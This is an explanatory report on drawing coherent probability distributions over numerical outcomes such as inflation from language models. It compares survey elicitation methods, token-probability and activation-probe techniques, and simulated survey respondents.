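# Eliciting coherent probability distributions over continuous outcomes from language models

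## What a probability distribution over a number is, and how surveys ask for one

A probability distribution over a numerical quantity assigns a probability to every range of values the quantity could take. Someone with a distribution for next year's inflation can say how likely the rate is to fall in any given range, such as 2% to 3%, as well as give a best guess. Elicitation means asking questions to obtain such a distribution. Economists have done this in regular surveys since 1968, and statisticians and decision analysts do it in interviews with experts. More recently, researchers have begun to put the same questions to large language models. The survey methods use definitions that apply to any forecaster, but they also make assumptions about the respondent that may hold only for people.

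### One belief in four forms

*Forecasters See Lower Growth in 2026* (Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2026) gives the probabilities that a panel of professional forecasters assigned in May 2026 to ten ranges of US core inflation (consumer prices without food and energy) over the four quarters to the end of 2027. The table below merges the four lowest ranges and adds a running total.

| Core inflation, end of 2026 to end of 2027 | Probability (%) | Running total (%) |
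|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 to 1.9% | 11.14 | 14.26 |
| 2.0 to 2.4% | 26.80 | 41.06 |
| 2.5 to 2.9% | 31.55 | 72.61 |
| 3.0 to 3.4% | 15.41 | 88.02 |
| 3.5 to 3.9% | 9.42 | 97.44 |
| 4.0% or more | 2.55 | 99.99 |

Suppose for now that one forecaster wrote this table. The middle column shows the forecaster's belief as bin probabilities. Bins are ranges that do not overlap and together cover every possible outcome, so their probabilities must add up to 100% (here the total is a hundredth short because of rounding).

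The right-hand column shows the same belief as points on a cumulative distribution function (CDF). The CDF, written F(x), is the probability that the outcome is at most x. If the bin "2.5 to 2.9" covers everything from 2.5 up to 3.0, then F(2.5) is 41.06%, F(3.0) is 72.61%, and the bin's probability is the difference, 31.55%.

A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The 10th percentile, for example, is the value with 10% of the probability below it. If each bin's probability is spread evenly across the bin, which is a crude approximation, the 10th percentile is about 1.8%, the median 2.6% and the 90th percentile 3.6%. A prediction interval is a pair of bounds that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Cutting 5% of the probability off each end of this distribution leaves a 90% interval from roughly 1.6% to 3.9%. The other three forms can be computed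 from the full CDF, but the CDF can't be fully recovered from them. An interval alone, for instance, doesn't show how the probability is distributed inside it or how far the tails reach.

Each figure in the table is an average over the panel. The spread of the combined distribution is therefore the average forecaster's own uncertainty plus the disagreement between forecasters, as Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues explain for the European Central Bank's equivalent survey in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*. This spread overstates how unsure a typical forecaster is.

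The panel's median point forecast for the same quantity was 2.6%. That figure doesn't show the 27% probability that the panel put on inflation of 3% or more, which a union negotiating a wage contract or a central bank setting an interest rate would want to know. A point forecast can also stay the same when forecasters' beliefs change. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for 2026 core PCE inflation (a related price measure) stayed at 3.3% between the second and third quarters of that year, yet the forecasters raised their probability that it would reach 3.0% or more. "Best guess" is also ambiguous, because it may mean the average, the median or the most likely value, and these differ when the distribution is skewed.

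### Coherence, calibration, coverage and sharpness

Stated probabilities are coherent if they can all come from a single probability distribution. No bin may have a negative probability, the bins must add up to 100%, the CDF may never fall as x rises, and the 90th percentile may not lie below the median. Answers to separate questions must also agree. A forecaster is incoherent if their table implies a 27% chance of inflation at 3% or more, but they give 40% when asked about the same event separately. If they bet at both prices, a bettor can sell them a ticket that pays $1 in that event for 40 cents and buy an identical one back for 27 cents. The forecaster loses 13 cents whatever inflation turns out to be.

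Checking coherence requires only the answers. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so checking it also requires the outcomes. For example, events with a stated probability of 30% should happen about 30% of the time. For intervals, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, which should be close to 90% for 90% intervals. Sharpness is how narrow a stated distribution is, and measuring it doesn't require outcomes.

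A forecaster can be coherent and still be badly wrong. Suppose someone puts 80% on inflation between 8% and 10%, 20% on anything higher, and nothing on anything lower. The probabilities sum to 100%, and no combination of bets based on them can guarantee a loss. Inflation then turns out to be 2.6%. Professionals make milder errors of this kind. Allayioti and colleagues report that outcomes fall too often in the tails of the European panel's distributions, which suggests that its members are overconfident. Vansteenberghe's *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* reports that the panel's consensus peaked at 5.1% during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, while euro-area inflation reached 10.6%.

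A forecaster can also be calibrated but of no use. Suppose a country's inflation is 2% in half of all years and 6% in the other half, and each December the central bank truthfully announces the next year's rate. A forecaster who ignores the announcement and gives each rate a 50% chance every year is perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the forecasts give no information about which rate to expect in a particular year. A forecaster who uses the announcement can put 100% on the correct rate each time, which is equally well calibrated but much sharper. Coverage alone is even easier to satisfy, because a forecaster can get exactly 90% by giving intervals wide enough to contain any outcome in nine years out of ten and an interval that is sure to miss in the tenth.

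A single score can reward both calibration and sharpness. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a proper scoring rule that compares the whole CDF with the outcome. Lower scores are better.

### How economists came to ask for distributions

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US Survey of Professional Forecasters in the last quarter of 1968, and the Philadelphia Fed took it over in 1990. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) shows that the survey included probability questions from the start. The early questionnaires listed 15 ranges for the percentage change in nominal output and 15 for the percentage change in the price level, and forecasters gave a probability for each range.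 The ranges have changed several times since. The organisers replaced nominal output with real output in 1981, and the Philadelphia Fed added core inflation in 2007 and unemployment in 2009.

Two features of the design matter to anyone who wants to copy it. First, the bank sends out its questionnaire just after the government's first estimate of the previous quarter's output and prints recent data on the form, so it knows much of the information respondents had. Second, the inflation and output questions cover fixed calendar years. In every quarter of 2026, forecasters gave probabilities for 2026 and 2027, so the outcomes were closer in each round. Distributions can therefore be narrower in November than in February because less time remains, even if forecasters have not become bolder.

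The European Central Bank (ECB) launched its own Survey of Professional Forecasters in early 1999, shortly after the euro was introduced, when few people had experience forecasting the new currency area. About 58 forecasters respond in an average round. *Twenty years of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (de Vincent‑Humphreys, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) reports that they give point forecasts and probability distributions for inflation, growth and unemployment at six horizons. Allayioti and colleagues describe these as four calendar years and two horizons that roll forward with the data. The responses are mostly based on judgement rather than taken directly from a statistical model, as Vansteenberghe notes from the ECB's own special surveys. On average, forecasters spread their probability over nearly six ranges.

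Until the 1990s, most surveys of the public asked whether people expected an event, or whether they thought it "very likely", "fairly likely" or "not too likely". The economist Charles Manski led the move to numerical probabilities. *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations* (Armantier, Topa and colleagues, 2017) gives the reasons for the change. Verbal options are coarse, and some formats give people no way to express uncertainty. "Fairly likely" may also mean 55% to one person and 80% to another, and the same person may use it differently from one question to the next. Answers on a scale from 0 to 100 can be compared across people and questions, and researchers have found that they predict outcomes better. In the 1990s, respondents proved willing and able to give probabilities with some guidance, despite the objection that ordinary people cannot think in them.

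The New York Fed built its Survey of Consumer Expectations on this work. It ran trial surveys from 2006 and had people read the draft questions out loud and think aloud as they answered, then launched the survey in June 2013. Every month it asks about 1,300 heads of household three kinds of quantitative question. Respondents give the percent chance of a yes-or-no event, such as the stock market being higher in a year, a point forecast, and a full set of probabilities over ranges, which economists call a density forecast.

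For inflation, the ranges in the New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)* are 0 to 2%, 2 to 4%, 4 to 8%, 8 to 12%, and 12% or higher, with more ranges for deflation. Respondents first read a short guide to percentages, in which 2 or 5 percent may mean "almost no chance". The bank fits a curve to each person's answers and uses the distance between its first and third quartiles to measure that person's uncertainty. Armantier and colleagues chose to ask about "inflation" because a question about "prices in general" led some people to think of particular things they buy, and those people tended to give extreme answers.

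Duke University's survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) instead fixed the probabilities and asked for the values. The CFOs gave the return they expected on the S&P 500 share index over the next year, then a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. These two figures form an 80% interval, and the CFOs' intervals were much too narrow.

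Statisticians who need an expert's opinion as input to a statistical model use procedures closer to an interview than a questionnaire. In the "roulette" method, the expert builds a histogram by distributing chips over bins. In the quartile method, the expert gives quantiles by answering a series of questions. Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues applied these methods to language models in *Had Enough of Experts* (2024). They told a model to play an expert in a given field, follow an elicitation protocol, and finish by naming a distribution and its parameters.

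### What the methods assume about whoever answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. A piece can be a word, a fragment of a word, or a digit. Software draws one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next piece. The written answer is therefore one of many the model could have produced. If asked twice about next year's inflation, the same model may write 2.6% and then 2.9%, and if asked twice for a table of bin probabilities, it may produce two different tables. Always choosing the most likely piece removes most of this variation, but the model still computes a probability for every possible piece.

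Survey methods assume one stable respondent. The New York Fed surveys the same people for up to twelve months so that changes in the results reflect changed expectations rather than a changed sample. But the Philadelphia Fed warns that one identification number may have covered several forecasters in the early decades of its survey. The bank must also decide whether a panellist's number follows the person or stays with the firm when the panellist changes jobs. The respondent's identity is even less clear with a language model. A company can replace the model behind a product name, and the same model can answer as a central banker or a bond trader depending on its opening instructions.

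Selby and colleagues saw some of this. Several models appeared to give more cautious distributions, with fatter tails, when prompted to act as an expert or to follow a formal protocol, though changing the expert's sub-field made no noticeable difference. These experiments show that the role in the prompt can change the answer, but they were small and used models that are now well out of date, so they provide little evidence of how much it does so today.

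The methods also assume that all of a person's answers reflect a single distribution. Without one, a curve fitted to the bin probabilities would have nothing to approximate. This assumption holds moderately well for people. Armantier and colleagues found the answers in their trials largely consistent with simple laws of probability, but the New York Fed notes that respondents often give point forecasts that differ from the averages of their own densities. Part of that gap may be harmless, since a person asked for a best guess may report the most likely value instead of the average. The assumption is less justified for a language model. "What is the 90th percentile?" and "How likely is inflation above 3.6%?" are different texts, and the model may have learned typical figures for each kind of question without any one estimate linking them. The only way to find out whether its answers fit a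 single distribution is to compare them.

Finally, language models and survey respondents differ in what they remember. The New York Fed's web form displays a running total while people fill in their percentages, and asks them to change the numbers if the total is not 100. This works because respondents can see their earlier entries and remember what they meant by them. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to another unless the software supplies the earlier text. Within a single conversation, every earlier answer is part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so a table that adds up to 100% may reflect simple arithmetic on visible figures rather than a settled view of inflation. Asking the questions in separate conversations is a harder test, since the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. It also lets researchers ask the same model an identical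 question a thousand times with no memory of the earlier answers, which is impossible with people.

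## Deciding which distribution to measure

Anyone who wants a language model's distribution for next year's inflation has to decide two things before writing a prompt. The first is how to extract the distribution, because different methods can yield different distributions from the same model and question. The second is whose forecast to ask for: the model's own, that of an imagined survey respondent, or a prediction of what a real respondent answered. The resulting numbers look alike, but they measure different things and need different checks.

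### Four distributions for one question

A stated distribution is the one a model writes out when asked for probabilities, quantiles or parameters. A sampled distribution is the spread of the model's answers when it is asked for a single number many times. Token probabilities are the model's probabilities for the next piece of text (a token), which a researcher can combine digit by digit into a distribution over complete numbers. An internal readout uses a second, much smaller model, trained to convert the first model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing the text) into quantiles.

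| Distribution | Access needed | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The written answer | One call |
| Sampled | The written answers, preferably with control over the randomness settings | One call per answer, often 50 to 100 |
| Token probabilities | The probability of every candidate digit | One run of the model per partial number, about 21 for values from 0.0 to 9.9 |
| Internal readout | The model's weights and activations | One run, after training on sampled answers to thousands of other questions |

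A company that sells access only to written answers therefore rules out token probabilities and internal readouts.

Sampling, token probabilities and internal readouts are all ways to estimate the distribution of numbers the model would write in reply to a question. A stated distribution is one the model describes in a single reply, and it need not match the distribution of replies. For example, if the question is how many heads will come up in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the best single guess is 50. A good model will write 50 every time, so the sampled distribution has no spread. The correct stated distribution has a standard deviation of 5 and a 90% interval from about 42 to 58. Sampling could recover that uncertainty if the prompt asked for one possible result instead of the best guess, or if the model were continuing a list of past results.

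Two software settings also affect the spread of sampled answers, so a researcher can widen or narrow the distribution without changing the model or the question. Temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for three digits become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely digit. Top-p discards unlikely tokens before the draw. At 0.95 it keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, which thins the tails of the sampled distribution.

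Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this limits what token probabilities can show. Let r stand for a piece of reasoning and y for the number at the end of it. The probability of an answer is then

p(y) = Σ p(r) p(y | r),

summed over all the reasoning the model might have written. The digit probabilities at the end of one such text give only p(y | r). If the reasoning concludes that inflation will be "about 2.7%", nearly all the probability will be on 2.7, even if other attempts would have ended at 2.2 or 3.5. To measure the full spread, a researcher has to sample the reasoning and the answer together, many times.

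### Reading a distribution from digit probabilities

*LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for building numerical distributions from token probabilities. Suppose a prompt ends where an inflation rate should come next, and the model gives the digit "2" a probability of 0.60. The researcher appends the 2 and runs the model again, and the decimal point gets 0.95. After "2." the digit "6" gets 0.20. Multiplying the three gives 0.114, so the model puts 11.4% on answers that begin with 2.6, the bin from 2.6 up to 2.7. Covering every value from 0.0 to 9.9 takes one run for the first digit, ten for the decimal point and ten for the digit after it. Dividing each bin's probability by its width gives a density. Another decimal place makes the bins ten times narrower but requires many more runs.

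The probability of writing "12" can include the probability of longer numbers that begin with it, such as 120 and 12,000. Requeima and colleagues therefore put an end marker after every number in the prompt and included the marker's probability in the product. This creates a smaller problem, because the probability of "12" followed by the marker is the probability of writing exactly 12, which may leave out answers such as 12.4 that belong in the same bin. They acknowledged that the method does not guarantee the right probability for a bin. As a check, they drew 1,000 samples at each point on three test curves and plotted them beside the distributions from token probabilities. The plots looked alike, but the researchers did not measure the distance between the distributions.

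The distributions forecast simple curves well. Requeima and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral 8x7B noisy points from each of 12 mathematical functions and asked for values elsewhere on the curve. On 10 of the 12 functions, the model assigned higher probability to the true values than did a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that gives a distribution for each unknown point. In a separate test with data that split into two branches, Llama-3-70B gave a distribution with two peaks, which a single interval would not have shown.

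Small changes to the prompt affected accuracy, however. With 20 points from a quadratic curve, Llama-2-7B's average error was 0.063 when the points nearest the target came last and 0.146 when the same points were in random order. The distribution depends on both the model and the prompt. If earlier predictions stay in the text while the model makes the next one, the result is a joint distribution over several quantities that depends on the order of the questions.

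Token probabilities can also supply prediction intervals for questions in words, as in the FermiEval benchmark of estimation questions.

### Reading quantiles from activations

Going through the digits is slow, and the size of a number often becomes clear only late in the process. After writing "34", a model may stop, add a decimal point or add three more digits. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether the activations already contain the distribution of the coming number before the model has written any of it. ("Autoregression" here means producing a number one token at a time.)

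Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model that treats each digit as a separate token. The prompts were bare lists of 3 to 40 numbers that followed sine waves, other curves or random noise, on scales from 1 to 10,000. For each list, they sampled 100 next numbers at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. They also recorded the activations at the last token in the model's final eight layers, a total of 32,768 values per list. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict features of the 100 samples from those values alone.

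Ordinary training fails because the numbers vary so widely in scale that errors on numbers in the thousands outweigh errors on numbers below 1. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split each number y into a magnitude, m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋, and a scaled value, y/10^m. The number 347.2 has magnitude 2 and scaled value 3.472. One part of the probe gives a probability for each magnitude, and the other predicts the scaled value for each magnitude. For point predictions, the probe averages over the three most likely magnitudes, weighted by their probabilities. The probe identified the right magnitude more than 90% of the time. On the smallest-scale lists, the split design reduced squared errors by 33 to 42% compared with an ordinary network that used the same activations.

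To recover the spread, they trained the probe to predict seven quantiles of the samples: the 2.5th, 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 95th and 97.5th percentiles. The training used the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a predicted quantile q and a sampled answer y, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q,
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

For the 95th percentile, a sample one unit above the prediction adds 0.95 to the loss, while a sample one unit below adds 0.05. In general, for a prediction q of the quantile at level τ, raising q slightly reduces the loss from each sample above it at rate τ and increases the loss from each sample below it at rate 1 − τ. The two effects cancel when a share τ of the samples lies below q, which makes q the τ-quantile. The method works without assuming a shape for the distribution.

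Averaged over many lists, the recovered intervals were close to the right width. Depending on the scale of the data, the 50% intervals contained 48.2 to 52.7% of the model's samples, the 90% intervals 90.5 to 91.3%, and the 95% intervals 95.4 to 96.1%. For Phi-3.5-mini, another small open model, the 90% intervals contained slightly less, 87.3 to 89.3%. These are shares of the model's own samples, not of actual outcomes, so if the samples are too narrow, a probe that reproduces them perfectly will be too narrow as well.

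Individual tails also have large errors that don't show in the averages. On the smallest-scale lists, where the model's median prediction lies between −1 and 1, the probe missed the median of the samples by 0.05 on average, the 5th and 95th percentiles by 0.40, and the outermost pair by about 0.6. Some of this error is noise in the target, since only two or three of 100 samples fall below the 2.5th percentile. Even so, the probe's outer quantiles are at best a rough guide for any one list.

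The probe's performance fell further on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues also used about 45,000 real sequences from 31 datasets, such as airline passenger numbers and US births. A probe trained on other sequences from the same datasets produced 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the model's samples. The share dropped to 82.1% for datasets left out of training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial lists.

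The probe is faster than sampling. On one H100 chip, reading a median from the probe took 0.034 seconds, against 1.59 seconds for one sampled answer and 3.28 seconds for 100. The probe's point predictions of the actual next value were about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples. But the probe has to be trained on sampled answers. Generating them took up to ten hours for each scale of data, and training took up to four more, so the method saves time only for a large number of similar questions.

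Piskorz and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on lists without any words, a very different setting from asking a current frontier model about inflation. Neither they nor Requeima and colleagues asked their models to write out a distribution as well, so their results don't show how closely stated quantiles would match sampled ones.

### The model's forecast, a role, or a real person's answer

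A prompt can ask for the model's own forecast, such as the probability that inflation will be between 2 and 3%, which should match what happens to inflation. It can also tell the model to answer as a 45-year-old renter, in which case the forecast should match what people of that description say. Or it can supply a real person's earlier answers and ask what that person said this month, and the prediction should then match that answer, however mistaken it was. These aims can conflict. *Representative Agents in Disguise* (Rillo, 2025) reports that respondents to the New York Fed's consumer survey expected inflation of 5.9% on average between 2013 and 2024. That was far above actual inflation for most of that period, so a model that imitated these respondents well would forecast inflation badly.

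Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, gave a model roles to play but judged its answers mainly by their accuracy as forecasts. They collected public information about members of the Philadelphia Fed's panel, such as their degrees, employers and job titles, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini forecast as each member for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompts included the economic data available at the time and the panel's previous median forecasts. The simulated forecasts of real output and unemployment were more accurate than the human ones in 63 to 81% of survey rounds.

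Much of that accuracy came from the human forecasts and data in the prompt. Without them, errors in the output forecasts rose by 53% four quarters ahead and more than sevenfold for the current quarter, while removing the personal details usually made little difference. In 2024, after the model's training data ended, the human median was often more accurate, though a few quarters are too few to be conclusive. Hansen and colleagues asked only for point forecasts and left out the panel's probability questions.

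A histogram of simulated survey answers counts respondents, though it is easy to mistake for a table of bin probabilities. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, simulated the Bank of England's survey of the public, which offers ranges as answers. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the age, income, housing, region and other traits of real respondents. They chose this old model because its training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation. Each simulated respondent picked one range for price changes over the past year, such as "risen by 13-14%", without saying how likely any range was.

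The simulated answers depended strongly on the price information in the prompt. For February 2023, the average was 3.2% when the prompt contained only personal traits and 10.8% when it also gave recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and other goods. Real respondents averaged about 8.6%, and official inflation was 9.2%. The decent match with real respondents did not carry over to horizons of two and five years, where the simulated averages stayed above 5% while those of real respondents fell below 4%.

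In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) measured real people's distributions rather than the models' own. They asked 13 language models to predict American households' answers to six surveys, given each household's traits, its earlier answers and the state of the economy. Five of the 32 tasks call for probabilities. One includes the probabilities that respondents to the New York Fed's survey gave to ranges of inflation, and the other four concern events such as losing a job or moving house.

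The score for these tasks is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and the actual probabilities. Suppose a respondent put 60%, 30% and 10% on three ranges and the model predicted 40%, 40% and 20%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, so the distance is half of 40 points, or 0.20. The score ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

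Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 0.139 on average, about the same as a conventional machine-learning method trained separately for each task (0.141). No model beat the rule of copying the household's previous answer. One reason is that 26.9% of the answers in four of the tasks repeated the previous one exactly. GPT-5.6 sol and Claude Opus 5 did better than copying when people had changed their answers, but these gains were smaller than their losses when people had not. On questions whose answer was a single number, however, most models beat copying, and Fable 5.1 reduced the error by 12.2%.

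These scores average over tasks mostly about yes-or-no events, so they give only indirect evidence about inflation distributions. They also don't measure what a model itself would forecast. A model could score perfectly by reproducing the tables even if they put most of their probability on the wrong ranges. And each predicted table is a single best guess at someone else's distribution, with no indication of how far off it is.

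### Why disagreement is not uncertainty

Suppose 100 simulated forecasters all answer that inflation will be 2.6%. They don't disagree at all, yet each of them might give a 90% interval from 1.6% to 3.9%. Now suppose half are certain of 1% and half are certain of 5%. The standard deviation of the answers is 2 points, although nobody is uncertain. If forecaster i has a distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the distribution that pools all of them equally has

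variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

As in the Philadelphia panel's combined table, the σᵢ² represent the forecasters' own uncertainty, and the spread of the μᵢ represents their disagreement. Point answers contain no information about the σᵢ². Their spread is also an imperfect measure of disagreement, because randomness in the sampling adds to it.

In the Bank of England experiment, Anesti and colleagues simulated the November 2022 survey with the same respondents and economic information, changing only the temperature. The standard deviation across simulated respondents rose from 3.80 points at a temperature of 0 to 5.58 at 1.5. It was about 4.8 for real respondents, so a researcher could get a spread above or below the real one by choosing the temperature. The correlation between simulated and real individuals stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 across these temperatures.

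The extra spread had little to do with who the respondents were. In the February 2023 sample, personal traits explained 7% of the variation in simulated answers at a temperature of 0 and 1% at 1.5, compared with 11% for real people. Even the spread at a temperature of 0 is hard to interpret, because Anesti and colleagues shuffled the answer options separately for each respondent, and their order can affect the answer.

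The amount of personal information in the prompt has a similar effect. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict how optimistic particular chief financial officers had said they were about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Within a quarter, the spread of the predictions was on average 0.75 times that of the real answers. The ratio was 0.90 for executives whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 0.26 for those without earlier answers. Predictions for first-time respondents varied less than their real answers because the model had little information to tell them apart.

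Repeating the same prompt gives no better measure of uncertainty. Graham and colleagues made three calls for each of 6,075 answers, and about 96% of the variance was between survey answers rather than between repeated calls. The standard deviation across all predictions was 16.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of only about 3 points between repeated calls. But the predictions explained 27% of the variation in the real answers, so even after the best linear adjustment, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. An interval based on the repeated calls would therefore have been far too narrow. Graham and colleagues asked only for point answers, and the model might have given a wider, more realistic range if asked for one.

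A simulated respondent may not keep a consistent outlook from one month to the next. Rillo gave the open model Llama 3 8B 200 profiles from the New York Fed's survey, added local news, and asked for point forecasts in 13 monthly rounds. Among real respondents, lasting differences between individuals explained 47.2% of the variation in expected inflation, and the month of the survey explained 1.8%. Among simulated respondents, those differences explained 6% and the month explained 36.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results. The simulated respondents' forecasts mostly moved together as the news changed, so their spread in any month is a poor measure of the spread in a population with settled differences of opinion.

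### Matching the choice to the purpose

The model's own stated distribution is the natural choice for a forecast that someone will act on or compare with outcomes. It works with any model, and the question is directly about uncertainty. Asking several times shows whether the stated probabilities are stable, but averaging the replies may not make them much more accurate. When Huang and colleagues averaged 16 predictions from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the distance between its predictions and real respondents' probabilities fell only from 0.25 to 0.24 on the tasks without a policy change.

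Sampled point answers are suited to measuring how much the reply to an ordinary request for a number varies from one user to the next. The temperature and top-p should match what those users get. For open models that continue a series of numbers directly, token probabilities give more detail than a modest number of samples and can reveal several peaks. A probe is worthwhile when there are thousands of similar series and enough sampled answers to check it on the kind of data it will be used on.

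Assigning roles to a model is useful for trying out a questionnaire or exploring how groups might react to news, provided that real answers exist to test the simulation. For predicting a known respondent's missing answer, the person's own history matters most. In the study of financial officers, prompts with only that history explained 31% of the variation in answers, compared with about 10% for prompts with only a company profile or web search. Copying the respondent's last answer should be the benchmark, since it requires no model and no model beat it on household probabilities.

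To measure uncertainty within a simulated panel, the researcher needs a full distribution from each simulated respondent. The researcher can then average the individual variances and report the disagreement among respondents separately, as economists do with real surveys.

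## Asking for probabilities over ranges

A table of bin probabilities suits language models because one reply contains a whole distribution. But the choice of ranges can change the answer. Economists and psychologists have measured this effect in people. The evidence for language models comes only from related tasks.

### Setting up the bins

Bins can accidentally overlap at their edges. The New York Fed's consumer survey offers "between 2% and 4%" and "between 4% and 8%", so inflation of exactly 4% fits both. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues avoided this in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, where a question about the dollar's value in roubles used bins such as "greater than or equal to 80 and less than 85".

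The table shows the New York Fed's scale and the European Central Bank's scale for professionals. *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) reprints the first in full, and the second follows Vansteenberghe's description.

| Survey | Bins for inflation |
|---|---|
| New York Fed, consumers | Deflation of 12% or more, 8 to 12%, 4 to 8%, 2 to 4%, 0 to 2%; inflation of 0 to 2%, 2 to 4%, 4 to 8%, 8 to 12%, 12% or more |
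| ECB, professionals, until the third quarter of 2024 | Below −1%; twelve half-point bins from −1% to 5%; 5% or more |

Since late 2024, the ECB has used 13 bins, with the inner edges moved by a quarter point and the top bin starting at 4.8%.

The bins should be narrow compared with the model's uncertainty. If a model puts 90% on "2 to 4%", the answer gives little information about the spread inside that range. But with 30 bins, most probabilities would be 1 to 3%, and rounding could change them by half or more. Five or six bins with noticeable probability are enough to locate the median and quartiles fairly well. Equal widths make the answers easier to read. Placing an edge at any value that matters for a decision, such as a 2% inflation target, directly gives the probabilities above and below it.

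The two outer bins are open-ended and should contain little probability, but events can shift more into them. According to Becker and colleagues, consumers put less than 7% probability on inflation of 12% or more when surveyed between 2017 and 2019, and over 20% in March 2022.

The prompt also has to ask for probabilities that add up to 100%, and the researcher needs a rule for answers that don't. Becker and colleagues asked people once to correct a wrong total, then let them continue, and eventually dropped 20 of 1,301 respondents because of wrong totals. Vansteenberghe rescales the professionals' answers by dividing each probability by the total. If a model's table adds up to 105%, a bin with 40% becomes 38.1%.

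If the probabilities for the bins add up to 99% or 101%, rescaling them to 100% is harmless. Rescaling a total of 130% is a guess, because the excess may all come from one bin. It is safer to ask again in a new conversation and use the new answer, while keeping a record of the original and reporting how often this happened. Without that report, a model that often fails to produce a valid distribution will look as reliable as one that always succeeds.

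### From bins to a curve

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for next year's inflation:

| Inflation | Probability (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 2% | 20 | 25 |
| 2 to 4% | 40 | 65 |
| 4 to 6% | 25 | 90 |
| Above 6% | 10 | 100 |

The running totals give four points on the CDF: F(0) = 5%, F(2) = 25%, F(4) = 65% and F(6) = 90%. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to draw straight lines between them, which spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin. For a bin from a to b, the quantile at level p is then

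x = a + (b − a) × (p − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

The median lies between 2 and 4, at 2 + 2 × (50 − 25)/40 = 3.25. The lower quartile is 2, because the running total reaches 25% there. The upper quartile is 4 + 2 × (75 − 65)/25 = 4.8.

Straight lines imply that the probability per percentage point jumps at each edge, for example from 10% just below 2 to 20% just above it. A fitted smooth curve avoids the jumps but doesn't match the stated probabilities exactly. For example, the normal distribution fitted to the four points by least squares has a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Its quartiles are 1.95 and 4.65, and it puts 8.9% above 6 instead of the stated 10%.

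Economists often fit a generalised beta distribution, a flexible curve with a lower and an upper limit and two parameters for its shape. Becker and colleagues fitted it for respondents who assigned probability to at least three bins, and used a triangular distribution for the others. The choice of method can change the estimated spread. For the group that answered on the New York Fed's scale, the average standard deviation was 3.08 points with fitted curves, but 3.81 points when the researchers placed each bin's probability at its midpoint.

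No method can recover the tails, because the answer doesn't show where the probability lies inside an open bin. In the example, the 95th percentile is somewhere above 6. Straight-line interpolation puts it at 7 if the top bin ends at 8, and at 11 if the bin ends at 16. The standard deviation also depends on the assumed width of the outer bins. With each bin's probability placed at its midpoint, it is 2.03 if the outer bins are as wide as their neighbours and 2.33 if they are twice as wide, the width Becker and colleagues assume. The median and quartiles are the same in every case, so they summarise a bin answer better.

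Vansteenberghe ends the ECB's top bin at 10.62%, the highest euro-area inflation in the period, and warns that measured uncertainty in 2022 and 2023 indicates only an order of magnitude because so much probability was in that bin. A researcher who needs the 95th percentile should add bins further out or ask for that percentile directly.

Bins of unequal width can also produce spurious peaks. One of Becker and colleagues' respondents gave 10% to inflation of 2 to 4%, 15% to 4 to 8%, 45% to 8 to 12% and 30% to anything higher. These percentages have a single peak, but the 2 to 4% bin is half as wide as the next one. Per percentage point of inflation, the probability falls from 5% to 3.75% and then rises to 11.25%, so the implied curve has two peaks. This happened in 112 of 1,279 answers, and the respondents may not have intended the extra peak.

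### How the scale changes people's answers

People tend to give bins more equal probabilities than their beliefs justify, so the total for a given range depends on how many bins it contains. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities for all the bins and then adjust too little. A simple formula captures the idea. If a range covers k of n bins and the respondent believes its probability is q, the stated probability is

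λ × k/n + (1 − λ) × q,

where λ is the weight on equal shares. With λ = 0 the bins have no effect, and with λ = 1 the answer contains nothing else. Fox and Clemen found the bias in five studies, for continuous quantities as well as separate events. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

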